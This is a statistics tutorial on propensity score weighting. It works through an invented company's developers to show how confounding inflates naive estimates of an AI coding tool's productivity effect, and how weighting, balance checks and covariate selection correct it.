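# Propensity score weighting for estimating the effect of an AI tool: method, assumptions and limits

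## Why users and non-users of an AI tool cannot simply be compared

Propensity score weighting is a statistical method for estimating the effect of a treatment that was not randomly assigned. Researchers first use recorded characteristics to estimate each person's probability of receiving the treatment, called the propensity score. They then count some people more heavily than others so that those who received the treatment resemble those who did not. *An Introduction to Propensity Score Methods for Reducing the Effects of Confounding* (Austin, 2011) lists studies of Alcoholics Anonymous, small schools and kindergarten retention among the uses of propensity methods. In research on AI tools, the treatment is use of the tool, for instance GitHub Copilot, which suggests and writes code.

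Propensity score weighting is used because the difference in average output between people who use a tool and people who do not is not a reliable estimate of the tool's effect. *Evolving with AI* (2026) reports a similar comparison from software developers' logs, using the number of typed characters as a proxy for productivity. Typing rose by an average of 587 characters a month among developers who used AI and by 75 among those who did not. But developers whose coding work was growing anyway may also have been the ones who took up AI, in which case the same trends would appear even if the tool had no effect.

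### Two results for every developer, one of them missing

The people who use the tool are called the treated, or users, and the rest are the controls, or non-users. The outcome is whatever the tool might change, such as the number of code changes a developer completes in a week. A covariate is a recorded characteristic of a person, such as seniority or past output. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), who defined the propensity score in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, require covariates to date from before the treatment, so that the treatment cannot have altered them.

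Each developer has two potential outcomes: the result that would follow with the tool, written Y(1), and the result that would follow without it, written Y(0). The effect of the tool on that developer is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody ever sees this difference, because in any given week a developer either uses the tool or does not. For this reason Rosenbaum and Rubin describe the estimation of effects as, in a sense, a missing-data problem. (The notation also takes for granted that one developer's result does not depend on whether a colleague uses the tool, which teams that review each other's code may well violate.)

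Because individual effects cannot be measured, researchers estimate average effects, and two of these matter most. E denotes the mean, and Z equals 1 for users and 0 for non-users.

- The average treatment effect, or ATE, is the mean difference over the whole population: E[Y(1) − Y(0)].
- The effect on the treated, or ATT, is the same mean taken only over those who used the tool: E[Y(1) − Y(0) | Z = 1].

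The choice between the ATT and the ATE depends on the decision to be made. Austin contrasts an intensive programme for quitting smoking with a leaflet that doctors hand out. Few smokers would ever complete the programme, so the ATT, its effect on those who choose it, is more useful. Every smoker could receive the leaflet, so the ATE is the better target. Similarly, a company needs the ATT to decide whether to renew the licences its developers already use, and the ATE to decide whether to make the tool compulsory.

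### An invented example

The following numbers are invented, and chosen so that the right answer is known. A company has 1,000 developers. Of these, 400 are busy, meaning that they carry a heavy load of coding work, and 300 of the 400 use an AI tool. The other 600 are less busy, and 120 of them use it. The outcome is the number of changes merged per week, a merged change being a piece of code that the project has accepted. (Developers call it a merged pull request.)

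| Group | Users | Non-users | Merged per week without the tool | Merged per week with the tool | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy (400) | 300 | 100 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Less busy (600) | 120 | 480 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

A real analyst would never have the whole table. For the 300 busy users the 6 is missing, and for the 100 busy non-users the 8 is missing. What the company can see is that 420 users and 580 non-users merged certain numbers of changes, and the plain comparison runs like this:

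- Users: (300 × 8 + 120 × 2.5) ÷ 420 = 2,700 ÷ 420 = 6.43
- Non-users: (100 × 6 + 480 × 2) ÷ 580 = 1,560 ÷ 580 = 2.69
- Gap: 6.43 − 2.69 = 3.74

So users merge 3.74 more changes a week, well over twice as many as non-users. Yet no developer in the company gains more than 2 from the tool. The true averages come straight from the last column of the table:

- ATE: (400 × 2 + 600 × 0.5) ÷ 1,000 = 1,100 ÷ 1,000 = 1.1
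- ATT: (300 × 2 + 120 × 0.5) ÷ 420 = 660 ÷ 420 = 1.57

The ATT is the larger of the two because busy developers gain more and make up 71% of the users but only 40% of the company. For the 580 people who do not yet use the tool, the average gain from starting would be even smaller: (100 × 2 + 480 × 0.5) ÷ 580, or 0.76. A manager who used 3.74 to forecast their average gain would overestimate it nearly fivefold.

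The surplus in the plain comparison has a precise source. Without the tool, the 420 users would have merged (300 × 6 + 120 × 2) ÷ 420 = 4.86 changes a week. The non-users merged 2.69. Users were therefore 2.17 ahead before the tool did anything, and the gap splits exactly into two parts:

E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = ATT + (E[Y(0) | Z = 1] − E[Y(0) | Z = 0])

3.74 = 1.57 + 2.17

If the tool had had no effect, the first part would have been zero and the second would not have changed. Users would still have merged 81% more than non-users, and a dashboard would have shown that difference as a success for the tool.

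Busyness is a confounder here because it influences both whether a developer uses the tool and how many changes the developer merges. If busy and less busy developers took up the tool at the same rate, or if they merged the same number of changes without it, the second part of the sum would be zero.

A confounder can also make the tool look worse than it is. Suppose the company had promoted the tool mainly to its less busy teams, so that 100 busy developers and 480 less busy ones used it. Users would then average (100 × 8 + 480 × 2.5) ÷ 580 = 3.45 changes a week, and non-users (300 × 6 + 120 × 2) ÷ 420 = 4.86. The tool would appear to reduce output by 1.41 changes a week, although it helps every developer who uses it.

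### How real users differ from non-users

People do not take up AI tools at random. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) tracked which software engineers at Microsoft tried Copilot CLI in early 2026. Copilot CLI is a coding assistant that takes instructions in a text terminal and works semi-autonomously. Unlike most studies of adoption, theirs had a full list of the engineers who could have tried the tool. It also had records of each engineer's work over the preceding 13 weeks.

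Engineers who had been creating two or more pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of first trying the tool in a given week than engineers who had created none. Earlier use of Copilot in the code editor was also associated with higher odds, 83% higher for engineers with more than 60 days of use. Colleagues' use had the strongest association. The odds were 216% higher where more than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager were using the tool than where none were. Engineers whose direct manager used the tool had 82% higher odds. Length of service made almost no difference, except that the odds were slightly higher for people in their first year.

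A predictor of adoption biases the comparison only if it also predicts how much code engineers would merge without the tool, so these predictors are not all equally concerning. Past output is the clearest concern, because an engineer who merged a lot of code in the autumn will probably merge a lot in the spring, with or without the tool. The influence of colleagues is harder to judge. It distorts the comparison only if the teams in which the tool spread would have merged more (or less) code anyway, perhaps because their product was at a different stage.

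The invented example also exaggerates the difference in adoption between busy developers and the others. Their odds of using the tool are 3 to 1 and 1 to 4, a twelvefold difference, whereas Murphy-Hill and colleagues found a factor of 1.34 for past output. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Microsoft one concerns first use in a single week and adjusts for colleagues, seniority and earlier Copilot use. If the factor in the example were 1.34, with 200 of the busy developers and 256 of the others using the tool, the plain gap would be 1.44 against a true ATE of 1.1. That is an error of about 30% from one mild confounder, and real adoption has several at once.

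Confounding can also arise when comparing the same person across different weeks. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, note that a deadline or a productive stretch may raise both an engineer's use of Copilot and the number of pull requests they complete that week. In their Microsoft data, engineers who used Copilot more also tended to spend more time coding in the same weeks. Comparing an engineer's weeks of heavy and light Copilot use removes differences in skill and role, but not differences in how busy the weeks were.

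Comparisons between rival tools have the same weakness. Several studies have compared how often projects on GitHub accept code submitted by different AI agents. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) argues that these studies do not account for who used each agent or which model it ran on, and that the differences they find therefore combine the effects of the model, the tool and the users.

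### What a coin toss achieves

Random assignment makes treatment independent of the confounder. Suppose the invented company ignores its developers' preferences and randomly picks 500 to use the tool and 500 to go without. On average, each group then has 200 busy and 300 less busy developers. With that split, the treated merge (200 × 8 + 300 × 2.5) ÷ 500 = 4.7 changes a week and the controls merge (200 × 6 + 300 × 2) ÷ 500 = 3.6. The difference, 1.1, is the ATE, so no adjustment for the confounder is needed.

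The company did not need to know who was busy, because a lottery cannot depend on workload, skill, ambition, enthusiasm for gadgets or anything else about the users. It therefore balances unrecorded characteristics as well as recorded ones, which no later adjustment can guarantee. Randomisation also removes the distinction between the ATE and the ATT, as Austin notes, because the treated no longer differ systematically from everyone else.

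Random assignment balances the two groups only on average. A particular draw might put 210 busy developers in the treated half and 190 in the other, and the comparison would then give 4.81 against 3.52, a gap of 1.29. About one draw in five would be at least that uneven. But such errors can go in either direction, they shrink as the number of people grows, and statisticians can calculate their size in advance. The 2.17 of confounding in the plain comparison has none of these properties. A company with a million developers and the same habits would get the same wrong answer, only more precisely.

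### Why anyone settles for less

A lottery would solve the problem, but researchers cannot always run one. Austin, following the statistician William Cochran, defines an observational study as one that seeks cause and effect where the investigator cannot impose the treatment or assign it at random. For AI tools, much of the difficulty is that many people already use them. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools in the question-and-answer site's annual survey rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. JetBrains' *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026), which draws on a separate survey of more than 10,000 professional developers, put regular use at work at 90% in January 2026.

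With so few non-users left, a trial has to create its control group by taking the tool away from people who already use it. The trial then measures the effect of losing the tool, which may not equal the benefit of gaining it, because a developer who has worked with an assistant for two years also loses a habit. This concern helped persuade Heilman and colleagues against a randomised test at Microsoft. Some developers also declined to join a trial run by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, because they did not want to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

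Other treatments are too large in scale to assign at random. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), which studies how coding assistants affect firms' hiring and employment of technical workers, notes that experimenters can randomise access across workers but that equivalent experiments across firms are generally infeasible.

Randomisation is still practical for narrower questions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned to one of two AI models and all given the same task of speeding up a program that trains a model. Nobody had to go without AI, which avoids the problem of people refusing to do so. However, the result only estimates the advantage of one model over the other, not the benefit of either over using no AI.

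There are therefore several kinds of evidence on AI tools. Mathematical results establish what weighting recovers when its assumptions hold. In simulations, researchers build the true effect into artificial data, much as in the invented company, and measure how far the weighted estimate is from it when the assumptions fail. Weighted comparisons apply the method to real users and non-users, for whom nobody knows the true effect. Other studies follow the same people through periods of heavier and lighter use. Randomised trials come closest to giving a true answer for checking the other methods, but only for the people who agree to take part and the tasks they agree to do.

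## How propensity score weighting balances the two groups

In the invented company, 300 of the 400 busy developers and 120 of the 600 less busy ones use the tool, so their propensity scores are 0.75 and 0.2. For a developer with covariates x, the score is

e(x) = P(Z = 1 | X = x)

where X stands for all the recorded covariates together. If the company gave the tool to a random half of its developers, every score would be 0.5, and the company would know this because it ran the lottery. Without a lottery, an analyst has to estimate the scores from data on who took up the tool.

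With only one covariate, the company hardly needs a score. It can compare users with non-users among the busy developers, do the same among the less busy ones, and average the two results. This stops working as the list of covariates grows. Twenty yes-or-no covariates produce more than a million combinations, and almost every developer would be the only one with theirs. The score replaces the list with a single number between 0 and 1.

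### What Rosenbaum and Rubin proved

It is not obvious that one number can do the work of twenty. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved three results that explain when it can.

**The score balances the covariates.** Among people with the same score, users and non-users have the same mix of covariates. In symbols, X ⊥ Z | e(X), where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Suppose 100 senior developers and 50 junior ones all have a score of 0.4. On average, 40 seniors and 20 juniors will use the tool, while 60 seniors and 30 juniors will not, so there are two seniors for every junior on both sides. The proof compares two probabilities:

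- P(Z = 1 | X, e(X)) = P(Z = 1 | X) = e(X), because anyone who knows the covariates already knows the score.
- P(Z = 1 | e(X)) = E[P(Z = 1 | X) | e(X)] = E[e(X) | e(X)] = e(X), because the probability for a group is the average of its members' probabilities, and here they are all equal.

The two are the same, so once the score is known, the covariates give no further information about who uses the tool.

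**The propensity score is the coarsest summary that balances the covariates.** Rosenbaum and Rubin call any function b(X) with the balancing property a balancing score, and the full list X is the finest one. A function b(X) has this property if and only if it determines e(X). If it doesn't, it puts two kinds of developer with different scores in the same group, and the kind with the higher score will be more common among that group's users than among its non-users. The plain comparison has this problem in its most extreme form, because it puts the whole company in one group. Groups can be finer than the score requires, since everyone in each smaller group still has the same score. An analyst can therefore compare users and non-users with equal scores separately among seniors and among juniors to estimate an effect for each.

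**If adjusting for all the covariates is enough, adjusting for the score is enough.** Here the potential outcomes come in. The assumption of no unmeasured confounding is that, given X, tool use is independent of Y(1) and Y(0). Rosenbaum and Rubin showed that the same independence then holds given e(X) alone:

P(Z = 1 | Y(1), Y(0), e(X)) = E[P(Z = 1 | Y(1), Y(0), X) | Y(1), Y(0), e(X)] = E[e(X) | Y(1), Y(0), e(X)] = e(X)

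The second equals sign, where the inner probability becomes e(X), depends on the assumption. Therefore, among people with the same score, the difference in average outcome between users and non-users is the tool's average effect on those people. This also requires overlap, meaning that every score lies strictly between 0 and 1.

The balancing result holds even if there are unmeasured confounders, because it concerns only the measured covariates and the treatment. Estimating the tool's effect requires the further assumption that there are no unmeasured confounders, since the score cannot adjust for a confounder such as workload if nobody recorded it.

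### An idea from survey sampling

Rosenbaum and Rubin's 1983 paper used the score for matching, sorting people into subclasses and regression adjustment. Weighting dates back to Horvitz and Thompson's 1952 paper, *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, on surveys in which some members of the population are more likely to be selected than others. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator divides each sampled value by its probability of selection. If a survey includes one city household in ten and one rural household in a hundred, each sampled city household counts as ten and each sampled rural household as a hundred, and the estimated total is right on average.

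*Pseudo-Empirical Likelihood Methods for Causal Inference* (2024) describes how statisticians extended this method from surveys to treatments. Austin credits Rosenbaum with first proposing it for treatments, in 1987. The extension is simple if one treats estimating effects as a missing-data problem. All 1,000 developers have a Y(1), but the company sees it only for the 420 users. The users are thus a sample from the 1,000 values of Y(1), with selection probabilities of 0.75 for busy developers and 0.2 for the others. The non-users are a sample from the 1,000 values of Y(0), with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.8 respectively. Inverse-propensity weighting (IPW) divides by these probabilities, so each user has a weight of 1/e(x) and each non-user a weight of 1/(1 − e(x)).

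The one large difference from survey weighting is that the analyst doesn't know the selection probabilities. Survey designers know them because they set them, but developers choose for themselves whether to use an AI tool, and the analyst has to guess what that choice depended on.

### Why the weighted mean is right

Under the method's assumptions, the mean of ZY/e(X) over the whole company equals E[Y(1)], the mean output if everyone used the tool. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) proves this in a few lines, using each assumption at a different step.

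1. E[ZY/e(X)] = E[Z Y(1)/e(X)]. For a user, the recorded outcome is Y(1). For a non-user, Z = 0 and both sides are zero. The division requires overlap: e(X) must be above zero for every kind of developer.
2. This equals E[ E[Z Y(1) | X] / e(X) ]. The average is now in two stages, first within each kind of developer and then across kinds. This needs no assumption.
3. This equals E[ E[Z | X] × E[Y(1) | X] / e(X) ]. The mean of a product is the product of the means only if the two quantities are independent, so this is where no unmeasured confounding enters.
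4. This equals E[ e(X) × E[Y(1) | X] / e(X) ], because the mean of Z for developers of one kind is their score. The scores cancel and leave E[ E[Y(1) | X] ], which is E[Y(1)].

The cancellation works only if the weights use the true propensity score, so the analyst also needs a correct model of who uses the tool. By the same argument, applied to non-users, the mean of (1 − Z)Y/(1 − e(X)) equals E[Y(0)] if e(X) is below one. Subtracting E[Y(0)] from E[Y(1)] gives the ATE.

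### The invented company, solved

The plain comparison put users 3.74 merged changes a week ahead, when the true ATE was 1.1. The weights correct this as follows.

| Group | Score | Users | Weight | Weighted users | Non-users | Weight | Weighted non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 0.75 | 300 | 1.33 | 400 | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| Less busy | 0.2 | 120 | 5 | 600 | 480 | 1.25 | 600 |

Each side is now a pseudo-population with the same make-up as the company, 400 busy developers and 600 less busy ones. The means are:

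- Users: (400 × 8 + 600 × 2.5) ÷ 1,000 = 4.7
- Non-users: (400 × 6 + 600 × 2) ÷ 1,000 = 3.6
- Difference: 4.7 − 3.6 = 1.1

These are the same means that the lottery would give on average. The calculation uses only outcomes the company can observe, which are 8 and 2.5 for users and 6 and 2 for non-users. Large weights go to developers whose choice about the tool was less common among similar developers. Only 100 busy developers went without the tool, so each gets a weight of 4, representing themselves and three busy users whose output without the tool nobody can observe.

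Weighting corrects for confounding in either direction. When the company promoted the tool to its less busy teams, the plain comparison showed a loss of 1.41. The propensity scores were 0.25 and 0.8, and the weighted difference was again 1.1.

Comparing users with non-users inside each group and averaging gives the same answer, since 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. *A First Course in Causal Inference* includes an exercise to show that stratification, regression and weighting give identical results when there is one covariate with a few values and no model restricts the fit. The results differ only when there are too many combinations of covariate values to count people in each, and a model has to fill the gaps.

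### Normalised and stabilised weights

In the example, the users' weights add up to exactly 1,000, the number of people in the study. In real data the two numbers rarely match, so the analyst has to choose which one to divide each group's weighted total by. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides it by the number of people in the study. The normalised, or Hájek, estimator divides it by the sum of the weights in that group.

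Suppose a poor model gives busy developers a score of 0.70 instead of 0.75. The users' weights then add up to 1,029 and the non-users' to 933. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the effect is 1.73 and the normalised estimate is 1.36. Both are too high, but the normalised estimate is much closer to the true effect of 1.1. If an automatic process credited every developer with ten extra changes a week, the tool's effect would not change, but the Horvitz–Thompson estimate would rise from 1.73 to 2.68. The normalised estimate would stay at 1.36.

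Normalising the weights can change the estimate substantially in real data too. *A First Course in Causal Inference* estimates the effect of school meals on children's body mass index. The unnormalised (Horvitz–Thompson) estimate is −1.52, with a standard error of 0.50, which looks like a clear reduction. The normalised estimate is −0.16, with a standard error of 0.26, and regression gives −0.02. There is little reason to prefer the unnormalised version in practice.

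Stabilised weights replace the 1 on top of the fraction with the overall share of users or non-users. In the company these shares are 0.42 and 0.58, so busy users have a weight of 0.42 ÷ 0.75 = 0.56 and less busy users 0.42 ÷ 0.2 = 2.1. The pseudo-population then contains 420 users and 580 non-users, as the company does, instead of 1,000 of each. Austin presents stabilisation as a response to unstable weights. It helps with treatments that change over time, for which *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* notes that stabilised weights are typically less extreme. For a single decision to use a tool or not, it cannot change a normalised estimate, because it multiplies every user's weight by the same number, so a less busy user still counts 3.75 times as much as a busy one.

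### Weights for the effect on the treated

For the ATT, the users are the population of interest, so each keeps a weight of 1. Each non-user gets a weight of e(x)/(1 − e(x)), the odds of using the tool, to make the non-users as a group resemble the users. This weight is 3 for busy non-users and 0.25 for the others, so the 100 busy non-users count as 300 and the 480 others count as 120, the same numbers as among the users. The non-users' weighted mean output is (300 × 6 + 120 × 2) ÷ 420 = 4.86. This is what the users would have averaged without the tool, so the ATT is 6.43 − 4.86 = 1.57.

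| Question | Users' weight | Non-users' weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on everyone (ATE) | 1/e | 1/(1 − e) | 1.1 |
| Effect on current users (ATT) | 1 | e/(1 − e) | 1.57 |
| Effect on current non-users | (1 − e)/e | 1 | 0.76 |

(Overlap weights, 1 − e for users and e for non-users, favour developers who could have gone either way, and analysts use them mainly when overlap is poor.)

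The ATT also needs weaker assumptions. Given the covariates, tool use must be independent of Y(0), but it may depend on Y(1). The ATT can therefore still be estimated if developers take up the tool because they correctly expect to gain more from it than others with the same covariates. Every kind of user must have some comparable non-users, but it does not matter if some kinds of developer would never use the tool.

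### Estimating the score

Most analysts estimate the score by logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of using the tool as a sum:

log[e(x)/(1 − e(x))] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

For the company, with x₁ equal to 1 for busy developers, the fitted values are β₀ = −1.39 and β₁ = 2.48. β₁ is the logarithm of 12, the ratio of busy developers' odds to other developers' odds. With more covariates, the formula makes being busy multiply the odds by the same factor for a new graduate as for a veteran, unless the analyst adds further terms. If the real pattern is different, the scores will be wrong. In the simulations in *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting* (Lee, Lessler and Stuart, 2011), logistic models of the wrong form increased both bias and standard errors.

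Boosting is a more flexible alternative that doesn't require analysts to specify in advance which covariates interact. It fits a long series of small decision trees that split people by their covariates, with later trees concentrating on the people whom earlier ones misclassified. *Evaluating treatment effectiveness under model misspecification* describes how to set the procedure to keep the version that balances the covariates best, which may not be the one that predicts treatment best.

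The propensity score is meant to balance the two groups, not to predict as accurately as possible who uses the tool. A model that predicted use perfectly would give every developer a score of 0 or 1 and make the comparison impossible. If a lottery decided who used the tool, the comparison would be ideal even though the score could not predict use at all. Many studies report the c-statistic, which measures how well the score separates users from non-users, but Austin notes that it does not show whether the model is correct.

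Some methods aim at balance directly. Thelen, Miano and Keele (2025), in *A primer on using balancing weights to estimate inverse probability weights*, describe methods that search for the weights that make the covariates most alike in the two groups, with a penalty for weights that vary too much. They tried one on 5,431 hospital patients taking two kinds of blood-pressure drug, with 33 covariates. Weights from a logistic regression removed 81% of the average imbalance, and the balancing weights removed more than 99%. The comparison was somewhat uneven because they fitted the logistic regression only once, without the revisions that analysts normally make after checking balance.

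### Standard errors

The weighted company appears to have 2,000 developers (1,000 users and 1,000 non-users), but only 1,000 are real. The 600 less busy users in the pseudo-population, for example, are 120 people each counted five times. Software that treats the weights as head counts will report far too much precision, so analysts use a robust (or "sandwich") standard error, which allows for unequal weights.

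The usual robust formula treats the scores as known, although the analyst estimated them from the same data. For the ATE in large samples, estimating the scores reduces the error, as the lottery example shows. In the unlucky draw with 210 busy developers among the treated and 190 among the controls, the plain difference was 1.29. Weighting by the true score of 0.5 leaves this difference unchanged. The estimated scores are 210 ÷ 400 = 0.525 for busy developers and 290 ÷ 600 = 0.483 for the others. Weighting by these restores 400 busy and 600 less busy developers on each side and gives exactly 1.1, because it corrects chance imbalances that weighting by the true score leaves in place. For this reason Williamson, Forbes and White (2013), in *Variance reduction in randomised trials by inverse probability weighting*, recommend considering weighting even where a lottery has already removed the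 confounding. They show that in large trials it always makes the estimate more precise.

For the ATE, a standard error that treats the propensity scores as known is usually too large, which is a fairly harmless mistake. For the ATT, it can be too large or too small. Reifeis and Hudgens (2020), in *On variance of the treatment effect in the treated*, simulated four situations, with 1,000 data sets of 1,000 people in each. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true effect 95% of the time. When the formula treated the scores as known, the intervals contained it 87%, 100%, 93% and 100% of the time. When the formula allowed for the estimation of the weights, they contained it 94% or 95% of the time in every situation.

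A larger sample does not solve this problem. *On the Conservativeness of Robust Variance Estimators* (Morita, Orihara and colleagues, 2026) examines models of the time until an event. With 10,000 people per data set, the usual formula's coverage for the ATT was still only 91.5% when the covariates predicted treatment strongly and the outcome weakly. A study of an AI tool could easily meet both conditions if it adjusts for colleagues' use, which was the strongest predictor of adoption at Microsoft but may be only weakly related to how much code an engineer merges.

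The bootstrap is the most adaptable remedy. The computer draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, estimates the scores again, recalculates the effect, and repeats this many times. The standard deviation of the estimated effects is the standard error. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (2025) points out that the sandwich formula changes with the model for the score, which makes it awkward to use with unusual models.

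Zhang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Variance and Confidence Interval Estimation in Small-Sample Propensity Score Analyses*, found that sandwich formulas can perform quite poorly in small samples. Treating the scores as known did not reliably give cautious estimates of uncertainty in these samples, even for the ATE. The bootstrap worked well when it drew users and non-users separately, so that no sample had very few of one group. In their example, which compared 76 treated children with arthritis with 596 untreated ones, the choice of method changed the statistical conclusion.

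### Checking the balance

Weighting is supposed to make users and non-users alike on the recorded covariates, and an analyst can check whether it did. The usual measure is the standardised mean difference, or SMD:

SMD = (mean among users − mean among non-users) ÷ √[(s₁² + s₀²)/2]

where s₁² and s₀² are the variances in the two groups. Dividing by a standard deviation puts years of service and lines of code on the same scale. Before weighting, 71% of the company's users are busy and 17% of its non-users are, which gives an SMD of 1.30. After weighting, both figures are 40% and the SMD is zero.

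By convention, an SMD below 0.1 in absolute size counts as negligible, although Austin notes that there is no universal agreement on the threshold. The poor model that gave busy developers a score of 0.70 would narrowly fail this test, because 41.7% of the weighted users are busy compared with 35.7% of the weighted non-users, an SMD of 0.12. Even an SMD of 0.1 on busyness would distort the estimated effect by about 0.23 changes a week, a fifth of the true ATE, because busyness strongly affects output. The same imbalance in a covariate unrelated to output would not distort it. It therefore makes sense to be stricter than 0.1 with the covariates that best predict the outcome, such as past output.

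Austin advises against using significance tests to check balance, because they can miss a serious imbalance in a small sample and will detect a trivial one in a very large sample.

If the balance is poor, the analyst revises the propensity score model, for instance by adding an interaction or a nonlinear term, and checks again. These steps don't require the outcomes, so the analyst can settle the weights before looking at them. This prevents the analyst from adjusting the model, even unconsciously, until the tool looks effective.

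Two groups can have small SMDs and still differ, because SMDs compare only means. Suppose the weighted users are half busy seniors and half less busy juniors, while the weighted non-users are half less busy seniors and half busy juniors. Each group is 50% senior and 50% busy, so both SMDs are zero, but no user has the same combination of covariates as any non-user. Austin therefore recommends also comparing interactions and whole distributions.

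SMDs also don't measure balance on covariates that nobody recorded. Suppose the company had recorded only which of its two offices each developer works in, and that the office has no connection with workload or tool use. Every developer would have a score of 0.42, the SMD for office would be zero, and the estimated effect would still be 3.74. A balance table full of zeros is evidence that the weights balanced the covariates in the table, but not that these were the right covariates to include.

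### Weighting compared with matching

Matching uses the same score to pair each user with a non-user whose score is close, and drops anyone left unmatched. The pairs are easy to explain and inspect. Austin reports that in some settings matching removed slightly more imbalance than weighting did, and that weighting may be more sensitive to errors in the score. But dropping people can change which effect is estimated. The company has 300 busy users but only 100 busy non-users, so if each non-user can be matched only once, 200 busy users are dropped. The remaining 220 pairs give an effect of (100 × 2 + 120 × 0.5) ÷ 220 = 1.18, which is neither the ATE of 1.1 nor the ATT of 1.57. If each busy non-user can be matched three times, matching gives 1.57, the same as the ATT weights.

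## Which covariates the method needs and which do harm

Balancing the recorded covariates helps little if they are the wrong ones. Adjusting for some pre-treatment characteristics makes the estimate worse, although many statisticians have advised adjusting for all that are recorded. Ding, VanderWeele and Robins (2017), in *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding*, connect this advice with randomised trials, which balance every characteristic that people had beforehand. To identify the harmful covariates, the analyst needs some knowledge of what causes what as well as the data, because two variables can be correlated for several different reasons.

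### Causal graphs and the backdoor criterion

A causal graph is a drawing in which arrows run from causes to their effects. The graph for the invented company has three arrows:

- workload → tool use
- workload → merged changes
- tool use → merged changes

A path is any route between two variables along the arrows, whichever way they point. Two paths connect tool use with merged changes. The direct arrow represents the tool's effect. The other path, tool use ← workload → merged changes, produces the confounding. It is called a backdoor path because it starts with an arrow into the treatment.

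A path can transmit an association or block it, depending on the variables along it:

- **A → B → C.** A and C are associated because A affects C through B. Adjusting for B removes the association.
- **A ← B → C.** A and C are associated because they share a cause. Adjusting for B removes this association too.
- **A → B ← C.** B is a collider, a variable that two others cause. This path transmits nothing unless the analyst adjusts for B, or for something that B causes.

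The computer scientist Judea Pearl used these rules to define the backdoor criterion. A set of covariates meets it if none of them is an effect of the treatment and together they block every backdoor path. Given those covariates, there is no unmeasured confounding, and weighting on them recovers the tool's effect if there is also overlap and the score model is right. In the company, workload alone meets the criterion. Pearl (2012) points out in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* that adjusting for the wrong covariate does the same damage whether the analyst uses regression, matching or weighting.

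### VanderWeele's rule

Drawing a full graph requires knowing how every covariate affects every other one. With 20 covariates there are 190 pairs to consider. VanderWeele (2019), in *Principles of confounder selection*, proposes a rule that mostly needs two facts about each covariate: whether it is a cause of the treatment, and whether it is a cause of the outcome. For an AI tool, the rule is:

1. Adjust for every covariate that is a cause of tool use, of the outcome, or of both.
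2. Leave out any known instrument, meaning a variable that affects tool use and has no other connection with the outcome.
3. Add proxies (recorded stand-ins) for unmeasured common causes of tool use and the outcome.

Adjusting only for the recorded common causes of tool use and merged changes can leave bias. Suppose a company moves some developers to a new product, where the team encourages the tool and the workload is heavier, and it records workload but not the move. If workload has no influence on tool use, it is not a common cause, so an analyst looking only for common causes would leave it out. Yet adjusting for workload blocks the path tool use ← move → workload → merged changes and removes the bias. VanderWeele reports that if any subset of the recorded covariates is enough to remove confounding, then adjusting for all the recorded covariates that are causes of the treatment or the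 outcome is enough too. This guarantee would not apply if the company had never recorded workload.

Adjusting for a proxy, such as a developer's past output as an imperfect measure of skill, usually but not always reduces bias. VanderWeele advises using only proxies for variables known to affect both tool use and the outcome, because a variable that reflects one cause of tool use and a separate cause of the outcome is a collider. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* (2024) gives a version of the rule that excludes instruments unless they are also proxies for an unmeasured confounder.

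*Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* (2021) is stricter and recommends including only covariates that affect the outcome. This conflicts with VanderWeele's rule when a covariate clearly influences tool use but nobody knows whether it influences output. VanderWeele would include it unless it is known to be an instrument. For most covariates in a workplace study, this seems the better choice, because leaving out a real confounder usually harms the estimate more than including an instrument of ordinary strength.

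Automatic selection cannot determine which covariates to include. Hours of coding may be correlated with both tool use and output, but the correlations don't show whether the hours caused the tool use or resulted from it. One common procedure keeps any covariate that changes the estimate by more than 10%, and VanderWeele notes that it can select a collider. Choosing covariates with the same data used to estimate the effect also makes the usual confidence intervals invalid, because they don't account for the selection.

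### Why better prediction can give a worse estimate

Analysts often choose covariates by how well they predict treatment. In *Variable Selection for Propensity Score Models*, Brookhart, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2006) tested this practice on artificial data with a known effect of 0.5 on a logarithmic scale. They created three unrelated covariates: a confounder, a cause of the outcome only and a cause of treatment only. They estimated the effect with different combinations of these covariates in the propensity score. The figures below are averages over 1,000 data sets of 500 people.

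| Covariates in the score | Bias | Variance | c-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.039 | – |
| Cause of treatment only | 0.73 | 0.046 | 0.76 |
| Confounder | 0.00 | 0.032 | 0.67 |
| Confounder and cause of outcome | 0.00 | 0.022 | 0.67 |
| Confounder and cause of treatment | −0.01 | 0.044 | 0.82 |
| All three | −0.01 | 0.031 | 0.82 |

The best model includes the confounder and the cause of the outcome, but its c-statistic, which measures how well a model separates treated from untreated people, is among the lowest. An analyst who judged models by this statistic would prefer the one with a bias of 0.73 to the one with no bias.

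Adding the cause of the outcome reduced the variance by about 30%. Adjusting for it corrects chance differences between the two groups, as weighting did after the unlucky lottery draw in the invented company. Adding the cause of treatment to the best model removed no bias and raised the variance by about 40%. It moved the propensity scores closer to 0 or 1, which left fewer comparable people.

Brookhart and colleagues used the score in regression and stratification, but Choi and Brookhart show in *Effects of Adjusting for Instrumental Variables on the Bias and Precision* that including an instrument in the score also makes weighted estimates of the ATE less accurate.

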